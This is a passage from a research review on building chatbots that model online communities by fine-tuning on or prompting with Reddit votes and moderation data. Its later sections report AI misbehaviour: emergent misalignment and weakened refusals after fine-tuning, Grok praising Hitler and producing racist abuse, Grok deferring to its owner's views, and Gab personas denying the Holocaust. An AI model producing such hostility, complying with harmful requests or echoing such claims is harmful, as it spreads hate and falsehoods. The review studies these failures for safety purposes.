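Lin and Wei also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on their community preferences but tested it on SocioBench, which asks models to predict individuals' answers to sociological surveys. Fine-tuning was more accurate than prompting with a person's demographic details. In most subject areas, though not on social inequality, it was also more accurate than prompting with statements by people with the same demographics.

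This is only indirect evidence about community norms. A person's opinion on the role of government doesn't show which jokes a subreddit will upvote. The improvement may also come from general training in predicting human choices, which had already helped Minitaur on SimBench.

### Fine-tuning against prompting on the same votes

Goyal and colleagues directly compared the two routes using 75,000 comments. Within each subreddit, they labelled comments with scores in the top 5% "high" and those in the bottom 70% "low", and used equal numbers of each. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random high comment above a random low one. Guessing would score 0.5.

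| Model | Comment only | With subreddit description and preceding comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, and three labelled examples raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.58 to 0.60. ModernBERT, a small model that sorts text instead of writing it, scored highest after training, at 0.74.

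Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. The model tended to reject short, witty or mildly profane comments as low effort, and it dismissed gaming forums' inside jokes as irrelevant. On expert forums such as r/AskHistorians, it approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

They also report that models given a simple prompt missed more than 80% of the valued comments. This is probably partly because the prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% by upvotes. A model that took the question literally would nearly always answer no, even though half the test comments were in the top 5%. The fine-tuned models could learn the even split from their training data. The advantage of fine-tuning is much less clear on F1, a score that combines how many valued comments a model finds with how often its picks are right. GPT-4o scored 0.48 when prompted to consider a standard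 list of human values, compared with 0.42 for the fine-tuned Gemma.

The trained models may not have learned much that was specific to each community. ModernBERT scored 0.73 when trained on all 15 subreddits together and 0.74 when trained separately for each.

### Training a model to write what members prefer

*ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) used votes to train models that write. The training data contained about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. Both comments in a pair answered the same question, and the preferred one had at least twice as many upvotes despite appearing later. The timing matters because early comments get more views and so tend to collect more votes.

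They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate the preferred comments, then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). If q is the question, c the subreddit's name, a⁺ the preferred comment and a⁻ the other one, DPO minimises

− log σ( β · [ log P(a⁺ | c, q ; θ) / P₀(a⁺ | c, q) − log P(a⁻ | c, q ; θ) / P₀(a⁻ | c, q) ] )

P₀ is the probability before this second stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds. The training raises the probability of the preferred comment relative to the other one. Ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent of a⁻, so the model never learns from the comment that members liked less.

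GPT-4 then judged which of two generated answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons won by the first method named in the column.

| Subject | Imitation: name or no name | With name: DPO or imitation | DPO: name or no name | DPO: wrong name or right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49.6 | 58.4 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Science | 50.0 | 57.4 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
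| History | 55.2 | 64.8 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Politics | 50.4 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 52.2 | 56.2 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

Naming the subreddit made little difference to a model trained only to imitate popular comments, except in history. After DPO, the name improved results in every subject, and the wrong name made them worse. This supports the idea that a model needs to be trained on what members rejected as well as what they liked. But DPO beat imitation with the name by almost as much when no name was given, so most of the gain over imitation came from writing comments that are popular in general.

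People also preferred the model that received the subreddit's name, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. The raters resembled each subreddit's members, but only 58% of them used the subreddit at least occasionally, and the raters often disagreed.

The results are weaker when checked against real votes. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of two comments users had voted higher. Adding the subreddit's name improved its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points (from 63.3% to 64.5%, on gender and sexuality). They suggest that the question often reveals the subreddit, which would make the name redundant. GPT-4 may also have favored answers that matched its stereotype of a subreddit. The study did not compare DPO with a large model prompted to speak as a member, so it doesn't show which route is better.

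### Predicting removals

The clearest result in favor of fine-tuning comes from predicting moderators' decisions. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 10,000 comments from each of 15 popular subreddits. Moderators had removed half of the comments. For each subreddit, the researchers trained a separate adapter for a small model on 8,000 comments and tested it on the other 2,000. They compared these fine-tuned models with larger models that they only prompted. Every model received the comment, the one before it and the subreddit's written rules.

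| Model | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, fine-tuned | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 72.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8% | 44.7% |

The prompted models did better than the fine-tuned ones on precision, the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed. The best prompted models led the best fine-tuned ones by about 8 points, and Command R+, a large model, had the highest precision at 85.5%. GPT-4o's recall, the share of removed comments that it flagged, fell from 55.7% to 44.7% between two versions released three months apart, so a moderator who relies on a commercial model may see its behaviour change even with the same prompt.

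On r/changemyview, a debating forum, the fine-tuned models averaged 91% accuracy. GPT-4o reached only 76.2% with four example decisions in its prompt, though Zhan and colleagues chose those examples at random. Forum members award a "delta" to users who persuade them, and moderators remove jokes about deltas. The fine-tuned models learned this from their training examples and even flagged some delta jokes that the moderators seem to have missed.

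Real forums remove far fewer than half of their comments. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of comments in popular subreddits are antisocial. The averages in the table imply that Mistral flagged 22% of acceptable comments and GPT-4o 13%. In a set of 1,000 comments with 50 violations, Mistral would catch 39 violations and wrongly flag about 209 acceptable comments, while GPT-4o would catch 22 and wrongly flag about 124. Only about one in six or seven of either model's flags would be correct, so moderators would still have to check them.

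The comparison may also have put the prompted models at a disadvantage. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, but Zhan and colleagues got the rules from Reddit's API, which returns a subreddit's current rules. A fine-tuned model could learn the older practice from past decisions, while a prompted model had only the newer rules.

### Written rules and past decisions

Newer models still struggle to identify rule violations even when they are given the rules. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell which of a community's rules a comment breaks, if any. It pairs each of 13,371 violations from 1,989 Reddit communities with an acceptable comment from the same discussion, so always answering that no rule was broken would score 50%.

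*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compares published PluRule scores with those of Jev, a model that returns a choice and its probability instead of free text. In some tests, Jev also received the five most similar past decisions from the same subreddit.

| System and what it received | Overall | Broken rule identified | Acceptable comment cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
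| GPT-5.2, rules | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| Jev, rules | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.2's best score was 57.7%, when it was also given the surrounding discussion. Jev's slightly higher score of 58.3% came from approving most comments, and it identified only about a quarter of the violations.

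Past decisions helped Jev more in the six communities with the most data, where they raised its overall score from 52.7% to 65.1%. A second model, Laya, gained little on the main test and got slightly worse in those six communities. Relevant past decisions can therefore make prompting considerably more accurate, but not for every model. The builder also needs a record of these decisions, which fine-tuning requires too.

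Vague rules are part of the difficulty. Rules range from a ban on posting personal information to "don't be a dick", an example in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026). Three people who sorted rules by subject for that study agreed only moderately. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that rules in a prompt can't fully control a model's behaviour, and they expect this problem to persist as models improve.

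Builders can also combine the routes by training a model to match comments with whatever written rules it receives. *Asking for It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2026) did this with moderation decisions from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network. The models beat earlier systems and also worked on communities and rules absent from the training data, so a new forum might not need thousands of past removals.

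### What votes and removals leave out

A low score doesn't necessarily mean disapproval. Goyal and colleagues excluded removed comments, so their "low" group consists largely of comments that got little attention. Scores also depend on when a comment appeared and how many people saw it, and popular comments attract more votes. Nobody can tell from a score whether a whole community mildly liked a comment or one faction loved it, because Reddit doesn't release individual votes.

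Some voters may not be members. In brigading, users of one subreddit move into another to sway its discussions, and their upvotes look the same as members' upvotes. Moderators also find brigading hard to judge. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) found in *The Gray Area* that brigading made up a larger share of the cases moderators disputed than of those they agreed on.

Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 mostly political subreddits and found that about one in seven belonged to a disputed case. Most disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, who usually restored what the bot had removed. One filter for a banned topic removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". A model trained on the first recorded action instead of the last will learn such mistakes.

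They also gave six models each subreddit's description and rules and asked them to predict the final decision. On a score where guessing gets about 0.5, the best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed and 0.51 on cases they had. Some of a model's errors in any removal test therefore reflect disagreement among the moderators.

Moderators and members can also disagree about what to remove. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 798 users of the forum where the fine-tuned models had done well. More than 70% of them supported four of its five rules. But their opinions of real reported comments had a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.45 with the moderators' decisions, depending on the rule. Under the rule that replies must challenge the original poster, users expected moderators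 to remove 39% of the reported comments, but moderators had removed 80%. Pairs of users disagreed with each other about 30% of the comments. A model that predicts removals on this forum with 91% accuracy has learned what its moderators do, which may differ considerably from what its members want.

Samory and colleagues note that communities also revise their rules as their membership changes and as outside events raise new problems. SLM-Mod and VASTU both use comments that are about a decade old. A builder can add a new rule to a prompt the same day, but a fine-tuned model can learn it only after moderators have made new decisions to train on.

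## Safety problems of models fine-tuned on community text

Fine-tuning trains a model to predict whatever members wrote, so a community model can learn their insults, mistakes and private details along with their opinions. Researchers have shown that models become more hostile when fine-tuned on real partisan tweets. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has little to do with the posts, such as whether the model refuses a dangerous request. The most dramatic evidence of this comes from artificial training data, so it is hard to say how much a builder working with forum posts should worry.

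### Hostility towards outsiders

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, measured how partisan text changes what models write about "us" and "them". They fine-tuned 12 models (four sizes each of GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) on the tweets collected for CommunityLM. Each model then completed "We are" and "They are" until there were at least 1,000 usable sentences of each kind, and a classifier labelled every sentence positive, neutral or negative.

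The researchers measured outgroup hostility as how much more likely "They are" sentences were to be negative than "We are" sentences, after adjusting for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They measured ingroup solidarity as how much more likely "We are" sentences were to be positive than "They are" sentences. They also measured both in human text and in real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Source of the sentences | "We are" more likely to be positive by | "They are" more likely to be negative by |
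|---|---|---|
| Web text used for pre-training | 68% | 69% |
| ChatGPT's replies to users | 71% | 40% |
| Users' messages to ChatGPT | 117% | 120% |
| The 12 models before fine-tuning | 86% | 82% |
| The 12 models after fine-tuning | 361% | 550% |

These percentages compare odds, so they look larger than the change a reader would notice in the model's sentences. The odds of an event are the chance it happens divided by the chance it doesn't. Suppose 20% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative, so the odds are 0.25. An increase of 82% gives odds of 0.455 for "They are" sentences, so about 31% of them would be negative. An increase of 550% gives odds of 1.625, or about 62%. In this example, fine-tuning doubles the share of negative sentences about outsiders.

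The instruction-tuned BLOOMZ models showed no significant outgroup hostility in the initial tests, but they too became substantially more hostile after training on the tweets.

All these figures come from the preprint, which tested 56 models. The version in *Nature Computational Science* covers more than 70, according to Gates Cambridge's *Are AI models as divided as we are?*, so its estimates may differ somewhat.

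Hu and colleagues describe the biases as amplified, but they compared the same models before and after training. They don't report in the main text how hostile the tweets' own "They are" sentences were. Running the same classifier on those sentences would show whether the models copied the partisans' level of hostility or exaggerated it. Copying is plausible because CommunityLM often reproduced its training tweets, although it was trained for ten epochs and these models for one. The experiment also had no comparison models trained on non-partisan tweets, so some of the hostility may come from Twitter in general.

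The researchers also tried filtering the training data to reduce the biases. They split the tweets into sentences and scored the sentiment of those containing words such as "we" or "they". Then they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on several filtered versions of the data. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences or half of the negative "they" sentences reduced the biases only slightly. Removing all the sentences of both kinds returned the biases to about the original GPT-2's level or below.

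This is encouraging, but the filter was based on the same kinds of pronoun that the test used as openings. A tweet such as "Democrats hate America" contains neither "we" nor "they", so it would have stayed in the training data. The result doesn't show whether the filtered model would write more gently about opponents it mentions by name. The filter also removes members' affection for their own side, which is part of how they talk.

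### Opinions that spread to other subjects

A model trained on a group's views about one subject may also change its answers on others. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six subjects, including immigration, race and science. GPT-4 wrote about 1,000 questions on each subject, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about one subject, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five. GPT-4 then labelled the models' new answers left, right or neutral. A model's score was its share of right-leaning answers minus its share of left-leaning ones, from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right).

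Both models moved in the intended direction on most subjects, including subjects that weren't in their fine-tuning data. For example, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science after fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about race.

Small amounts of data were often enough to shift the model's political leaning. After fine-tuning on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, Llama's scores on race and the economy approached −1, and its score on immigration went from roughly neutral to about −0.7. The same number of right-leaning answers moved it clearly to the right on race and the economy but hardly at all on immigration. The training still had a substantial effect when the researchers mixed 1,000 partisan examples with 52,000 general ones.

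The test may have pushed the scores towards the extremes. The paper's template for eliciting answers asks for a response that reflects "a distinct political ideology", which discourages a balanced one. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and graded the results, so the models may have scored highly by learning phrases that GPT-4 associates with each side. To check for this, Chen and colleagues gave the models the political compass test, which is scored by its own rules. The models again moved in the expected directions.

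None of this training text came from a community. Feng and colleagues did train on hundreds of thousands of Reddit posts, but this mostly produced small political shifts, though in smaller and older models. The format of the data may explain part of the difference, because an answer directly shows a model what to say when someone asks for an opinion, while a post is usually about something else. The risk is therefore probably greater for builders who turn a forum's posts into questions and answers than for those who train on the raw posts. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) also used structured tasks, such as political questions and gaps to fill in party manifestos. In that study, fine-tuning significantly shifted three models' ideology, while explicit prompts added only minor refinements.

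A model that extends a community's views on one subject to another can be right. Committed Democrats' and Republicans' views on immigration are a fair guide to their views on guns, so a model that infers one from the other may often be right about them. It is more likely to be wrong about a forum for gun owners or vegans, whose members may agree on one subject and little else. A test confined to the forum's usual topics would miss these errors, but builders can look for them by testing the model on other subjects before and after training. If they have no evidence of members' real views on a subject, they shouldn't present the model's answers about it as the community's.

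### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

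They looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had increased after the harmful training. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activity to see whether the model would misbehave.

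The feature with the strongest effect is called the "toxic persona" because it responds to toxic speech, especially quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Researchers often call a direction with such an effect a persona vector.

The results suggest an explanation that fits Marks and colleagues' view of base models as simulators of many characters. A model learns malicious characters, among others, from its pre-training text. Such a character would give bad advice, so making it more active is an easy way for the model to predict the bad advice it is trained on. The character's other habits then also appear when users ask about something else.

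If the toxic persona feature already responds to toxic speech, training on thousands of posts from an abusive forum might strengthen it directly. Wang and colleagues did not test this, as their human-written data consisted of computer code, answers to maths problems, and general questions and answers. After a few training steps on some of this data, GPT-4o began to produce incoherent text, some of which also looked malicious. Models that stayed coherent had misalignment scores below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. The researchers warn that more clearly malicious human text could have a stronger effect.

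Two other studies did use real social media posts. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 232,498 items from Reddit. They varied adapter size and the number of epochs together, from one epoch for light training to three for heavy training.

| Training on Reddit | Truthfulness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
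| None | 36.6 | 93.1 ± 3.7 |
| Light | 20.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| Medium | 21.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| Heavy | 21.4 | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

Truthfulness is the percentage of correct choices on a test built around common misconceptions. Alignment is a score out of 100 that another model gives to answers to questions used by Betley and colleagues. Even light training greatly reduced truthfulness, and heavier training made little further difference. The evidence that training reduced alignment is weaker, because even the lowest score, after medium training, has a margin of error wide enough to overlap with the original model's.

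Brach and colleagues included Reddit as a control because they were mainly interested in Moltbook, a similar site where AI agents write the posts. Training on Moltbook did comparable damage. Without the Reddit models, they might have attributed the damage to AI authorship rather than to training on social media posts in general. The drop in truthfulness is also hard to interpret for a community model, because a faithful copy should repeat falsehoods that members believe. This is useful to someone studying the forum but dangerous to someone asking the model for medical advice.

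Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained four instruction-tuned models on tweets and gave them a personality questionnaire. Llama 3 8B originally scored 2.2 out of 100 for psychopathy. Training on short, popular tweets raised this to 75.7, and training on long tweets with no likes, replies or shares raised it to 39.7. But the scores were erratic. In a separate comparison based on tweet quality, the model scored 9.3 when 80% of the tweets were junk and 46.1 when all of them were. Training changed the model's answers to the questionnaire, but those answers are a poor basis for predicting how the model will treat people.

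Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in a model by training it on only 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. They don't claim that this works for every kind of misbehaviour. Training a community model on an assistant's careful answers may also make it sound like an assistant again.

Better pre-training may do little to prevent misalignment from later fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pre-training, some of which misbehaved much less than the others at first. All four became misaligned after narrow training on material such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

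### Weakened refusals

Further training can weaken an instruction-tuned model's refusals even when nobody intends it. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that both harmless and malicious training data could have this effect (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). One reason is that fine-tuning changes the weights that refusals depend on. Training only to predict posts does nothing to preserve those weights, and forum posts seldom contain polite refusals for the model to imitate.

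Xing and colleagues showed experimentally how this can happen with tweets. They divided the tweets by length and popularity, and separately by content quality as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives Llama 3 8B's risk scores on two sets of harmful requests, where a higher score means the model was more likely to comply.

| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.2 | 61.4 |
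| Long tweets that got no response | 63.4 | 68.0 |
| Short, popular tweets | 70.8 | 88.8 |
| Tweets rated high quality | 61.8 | 83.8 |
| Tweets rated junk | 70.2 | 84.4 |

Every kind of tweet raised the risk. On the second set, tweets rated high quality did almost as much damage as those rated junk, so choosing thoughtful posts is not a reliable safeguard. Short, popular tweets did the most damage, and a builder who wants to capture what a community approves of might well choose its most popular posts.

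The tweets may not have caused the whole increase. After training each model on tweets, the researchers trained it on 5,000 general instruction-and-answer examples, which could also have weakened refusals. But that step can't explain the differences between models trained on different kinds of tweets, because all the models went through it.

A base model has no trained refusals to lose, but fine-tuning can still make a model without safety training less safe. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests and that already gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas. Training it on harmless human-written data raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original level.

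Xing and colleagues found that more instruction tuning and further training on clean text recovered only some of the performance their models had lost in earlier training. Mixing general instructions into the community's posts, as BluePrint did, doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse dangerous requests. Testing refusals again after fine-tuning is safer than relying on the original developer's results. If the public will use the model, a separate filter can check requests and replies without depending on the fine-tuned weights.

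### Privacy and consent

People reveal private information in forums, and a model trained on their posts may repeat it. When Brach and colleagues prepared their dataset, they found that even the AI agents on Moltbook had posted passwords, access keys for online services and the secret phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. They masked what their software detected but kept usernames, and they warn that the data may not be anonymous.

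Using an adapter and training for only a few epochs reduces the risk that the model will copy posts from its training data. A builder can also discard any output that closely resembles a real post, as Chu and colleagues did, but the remaining output could still reveal a private fact in different words.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that A is a training procedure, and that D₁ and D₂ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result,

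P(A(D₁)) / P(A(D₂)) ≤ e^ε

where P is the probability of that result. If ε is 0.1, including someone's posts can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so the finished model reveals very little about whether those posts were in the data. Training methods usually achieve this by adding random noise to each adjustment of the weights, which makes training slower and the model less accurate.

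The guarantee covers one person's contribution, but not information that many people repeat. If 50 members of a support group mention another member's diagnosis, removing one member's posts hardly changes what the model learns about it.

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried removing private information from text before training. They had a general model rewrite each text, replacing personal details with harmless substitutes. They tested this on more than 20,000 artificial sentences containing 108 kinds of personal information, such as passport numbers. The model replaced 99% of the private details, while a commercial detection service found 53%. The model sometimes replaced harmless numbers too, but less often than the service wrongly flagged them.

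Another test used models trained on invented company records in which the name of the next chief executive was private. A model trained on the original records correctly answered 26% of questions about private facts and 32% about public facts. A model trained on the rewritten records scored 0% and 25%. The commercial service also reduced the private score to 0%, but only by removing so many names that the public score fell to 0% too.

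Real posts are harder to anonymise than these examples. Someone may be recognisable from a job, a home town and an unusual illness mentioned in three separate posts, even if none of them contains a name. Jiang and colleagues leave inferences drawn from several documents to future work.

When a member deletes a post from the forum, it stays in any dataset that already includes it, and deleting it from the dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Brach and colleagues promise to act on requests to remove material from their dataset within 30 days. For a community model, a similar promise would mean training again without the post. This is practical with a small adapter, which trains quickly. Removal is easier still when the posts are in-context examples, because the builder can delete the post from the prompt. Neither method changes copies of a model that other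 people have already downloaded.

Community members usually haven't agreed to have a model trained on their text, and a platform's permission is not a substitute for theirs. Replacing a survey with a model, as Chu and colleagues did, spares vulnerable people the questions but also takes away their chance to refuse. Some communities have openly objected to researchers, including the subreddits that banned the *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* team. Anonymising the data doesn't resolve these objections, because people may dislike being imitated even if nobody can identify them.

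### What cleaning removes

Jiang and colleagues also used rewriting to remove toxicity from posts on 4chan, the forum whose text was used to train GPT-4chan. They took 100,000 discussions from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racist and sexist posts, and picked a message and a reply from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro listed any true facts in the exchange, turned them into questions and answers, and rewrote both messages in inoffensive language. They instructed it to keep as much detail as possible and preserve the messages' colloquial style.

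Rewriting the messages lowered their average score on an automatic toxicity measure from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini invented without any real posts. The rewritten messages were still much more varied than the invented ones and shared about as few phrases with one another as the originals did. Rewriting can therefore preserve the range of subjects on a forum better than asking a model to make up posts.

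A small Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten posts correctly answered 92% of a set of questions about facts in the posts, more than before training. It may not have learned most of those facts from /pol/, though. One of the sample questions in the instructions is who played James Bond in *GoldenEye*, which a model could easily answer without the posts.

The model's replies also sounded more human. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each reply came from a machine, and it failed to identify 31% of the fine-tuned model's replies, compared with 4.2% before training. The judge was a model, so the result doesn't show how many people would be fooled. The test also didn't measure whether replies sounded like /pol/, so a courteous reply could pass.

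Neither test measured what the cleaning removed. The instructions tell Gemini to preserve facts, but much of what /pol/ members express is contempt, which a neutral rewrite is meant to remove. Suppose someone calls a politician a traitor and uses a slur while complaining about a new tax. The rewrite might keep the complaint about the tax but lose the writer's hatred of the politician, and a model trained on many such rewrites would underestimate the board's outgroup hostility. It would also give moderators a poor idea of the abuse a newcomer might receive.

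Jiang and colleagues were trying to make more text safe for training general models, so this loss didn't matter for their purpose. They also didn't report results for a model trained on the original posts, which someone building a community model would need for comparison. The builder could then compare both models' opinions, hostility and vocabulary with those of real members who were not in the training data. The cleaned version might be good enough for a chatbot that explains what people on the board are discussing. A researcher studying hostility on the board would need a model trained on the original posts, and would have to control access to it.

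## Safety problems of prompted personas

Prompting a general model to speak for a group avoids several dangers of fine-tuning. The model doesn't train on members' posts, so it can't memorise private details from them, and its refusals stay as the developer left them. If the builder rents the model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that company's filters and monitoring usually still apply. The model is also likely to be far more capable than the small ones used in most fine-tuning experiments.

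Prompts are also risky because they are easy to edit, and a bad edit can reach every user before anyone has tested it. Most chatbots have a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025) that changing it can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

The provider's safeguards may also be weak. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 chats with six leading models between August and October 2025 to score how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist content. Claude came first with 80 points out of 100 and Grok came last with 21, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. The test did not use personas, but it suggests that the same persona prompt could be much riskier on one model than another.

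### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post. Over the weekend of 5 July 2025, xAI used the system prompt to instruct Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that by Tuesday Grok was praising Hitler, repeating stereotypes about Jews and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

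xAI blamed a different set of instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, an update to the code around the model accidentally added some old instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI then ran experiments to find out which lines had caused the trouble, and named three. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The last told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

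Only one of these lines is about politics. The other two resemble what a builder might write to create a convincing forum member. They made the posts in a thread work somewhat like in-context examples, so extremist posts drew extremist replies. xAI said the instructions led Grok to prioritize consistency with earlier posts over responding responsibly, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. A community persona that replies to the public could fail in the same way, and the posts that set its tone might come from people outside the community.

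The old instructions were active for 16 hours. xAI removed them, reworked the surrounding system and said it would publish the new prompt. It had already withdrawn the weekend's "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday, according to NPR. On Saturday it turned Grok's public replies back on, Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

The faulty update doesn't explain all of Grok's replies. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes a thread from the weekend before the update, in which Grok agreed that a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films and named Jewish executives. The weekend's new instructions are a more likely cause of that reply. According to The Decoder, the New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, and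 concluded that xAI had pushed its answers to the right. That supports the view that the weekend's instructions changed Grok's politics, though a move to the right is very different from praising Hitler. The weekend's instructions and those in the faulty update probably both contributed.

The episode also shows that prompts have the advantage of being readable. xAI found the lines it blamed within days by testing them, whereas misbehaviour that comes from training is much harder to trace. Outsiders can also check a published prompt. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI reversed the change, and one of its founders said that an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, as Fortune (2025) reported. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply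 to unrelated questions, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised edit. Requiring a second person to approve every prompt change might have prevented both incidents.

### Later incidents

Removing the instructions did not end Grok's problems. On 15 July 2025, xAI said that when users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it had searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked its opinion on a topic, it had searched for the views of xAI or Musk. xAI said it had adjusted the prompts (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that Grok 4's prompt also allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, even though xAI had removed that permission from Grok 3.

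In March 2026, X users asked Grok for "vulgar" comments, and it produced racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism, according to Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. An account with the branding of Celtic, a Glasgow football club, asked for insults about the club's rival, Rangers. Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster, in which 66 people died, DIGIT reported. It also blamed Liverpool supporters for the Hillsborough disaster, although a 2016 inquest had found that the victims were unlawfully killed.

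In these cases, users got outgroup hostility by asking for it, without the training on partisan posts that had increased it in other models. Grok also invented a grievance to go with the insults, so anyone who took the post as typical of Celtic fans would have misjudged them.

X opened an investigation into offensive posts generated by the Grok chatbot, according to Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026). Many of the posts were removed, but LBC found no announcement of new protections against requests for such posts. IBTimes UK reported that in August 2026 users again got Grok to post offensive messages.

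### Gab's partisan characters

xAI did not set out to build an extremist persona, but the far-right social network Gab did. It launched a chatbot platform in January 2024, and by February it had 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and the default assistant, Arya, as WIRED reported.

Most of the instructions that the chatbot Arya listed as its own required it to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam, that vaccines are bad and that the 2020 American election was rigged. Others told it which words to use for immigrants. A chatbot's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but Arya's answers about the election and climate change matched the list. The Hitler character denied the Holocaust when asked about it, as did a character described only as "sassy and offensive".

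The beliefs listed in a persona prompt come from whoever writes it. Some Gab users may hold all of them, but the method doesn't check how many do. Training on members' posts would at least have based the model on what members wrote. A list also covers only the subjects its author thought of, which may help explain why Gab's chatbot Arya changed so many of its answers when Brookings repeated a political quiz.

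Gab also offered left-wing characters, including Far-Left Helen and a transgender rights activist called Dakota, who both condemned Gab and its founder, Andrew Torba. Torba presented this range as proof that the platform was unbiased, but offering varied characters doesn't make any of them accurate. Dakota's condemnation, for example, began with "As a trans rights activist", which is how an outsider might imagine such a person talking.

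WIRED's report also shows how much easier prompting was than training. The fringe forum 8kun was training a chatbot on its own posts. Its owner expected the training to take about a year, and the answers so far were "practically incoherent". Gab used prompting to produce its 91 fluent characters in about a month and let users write their own.

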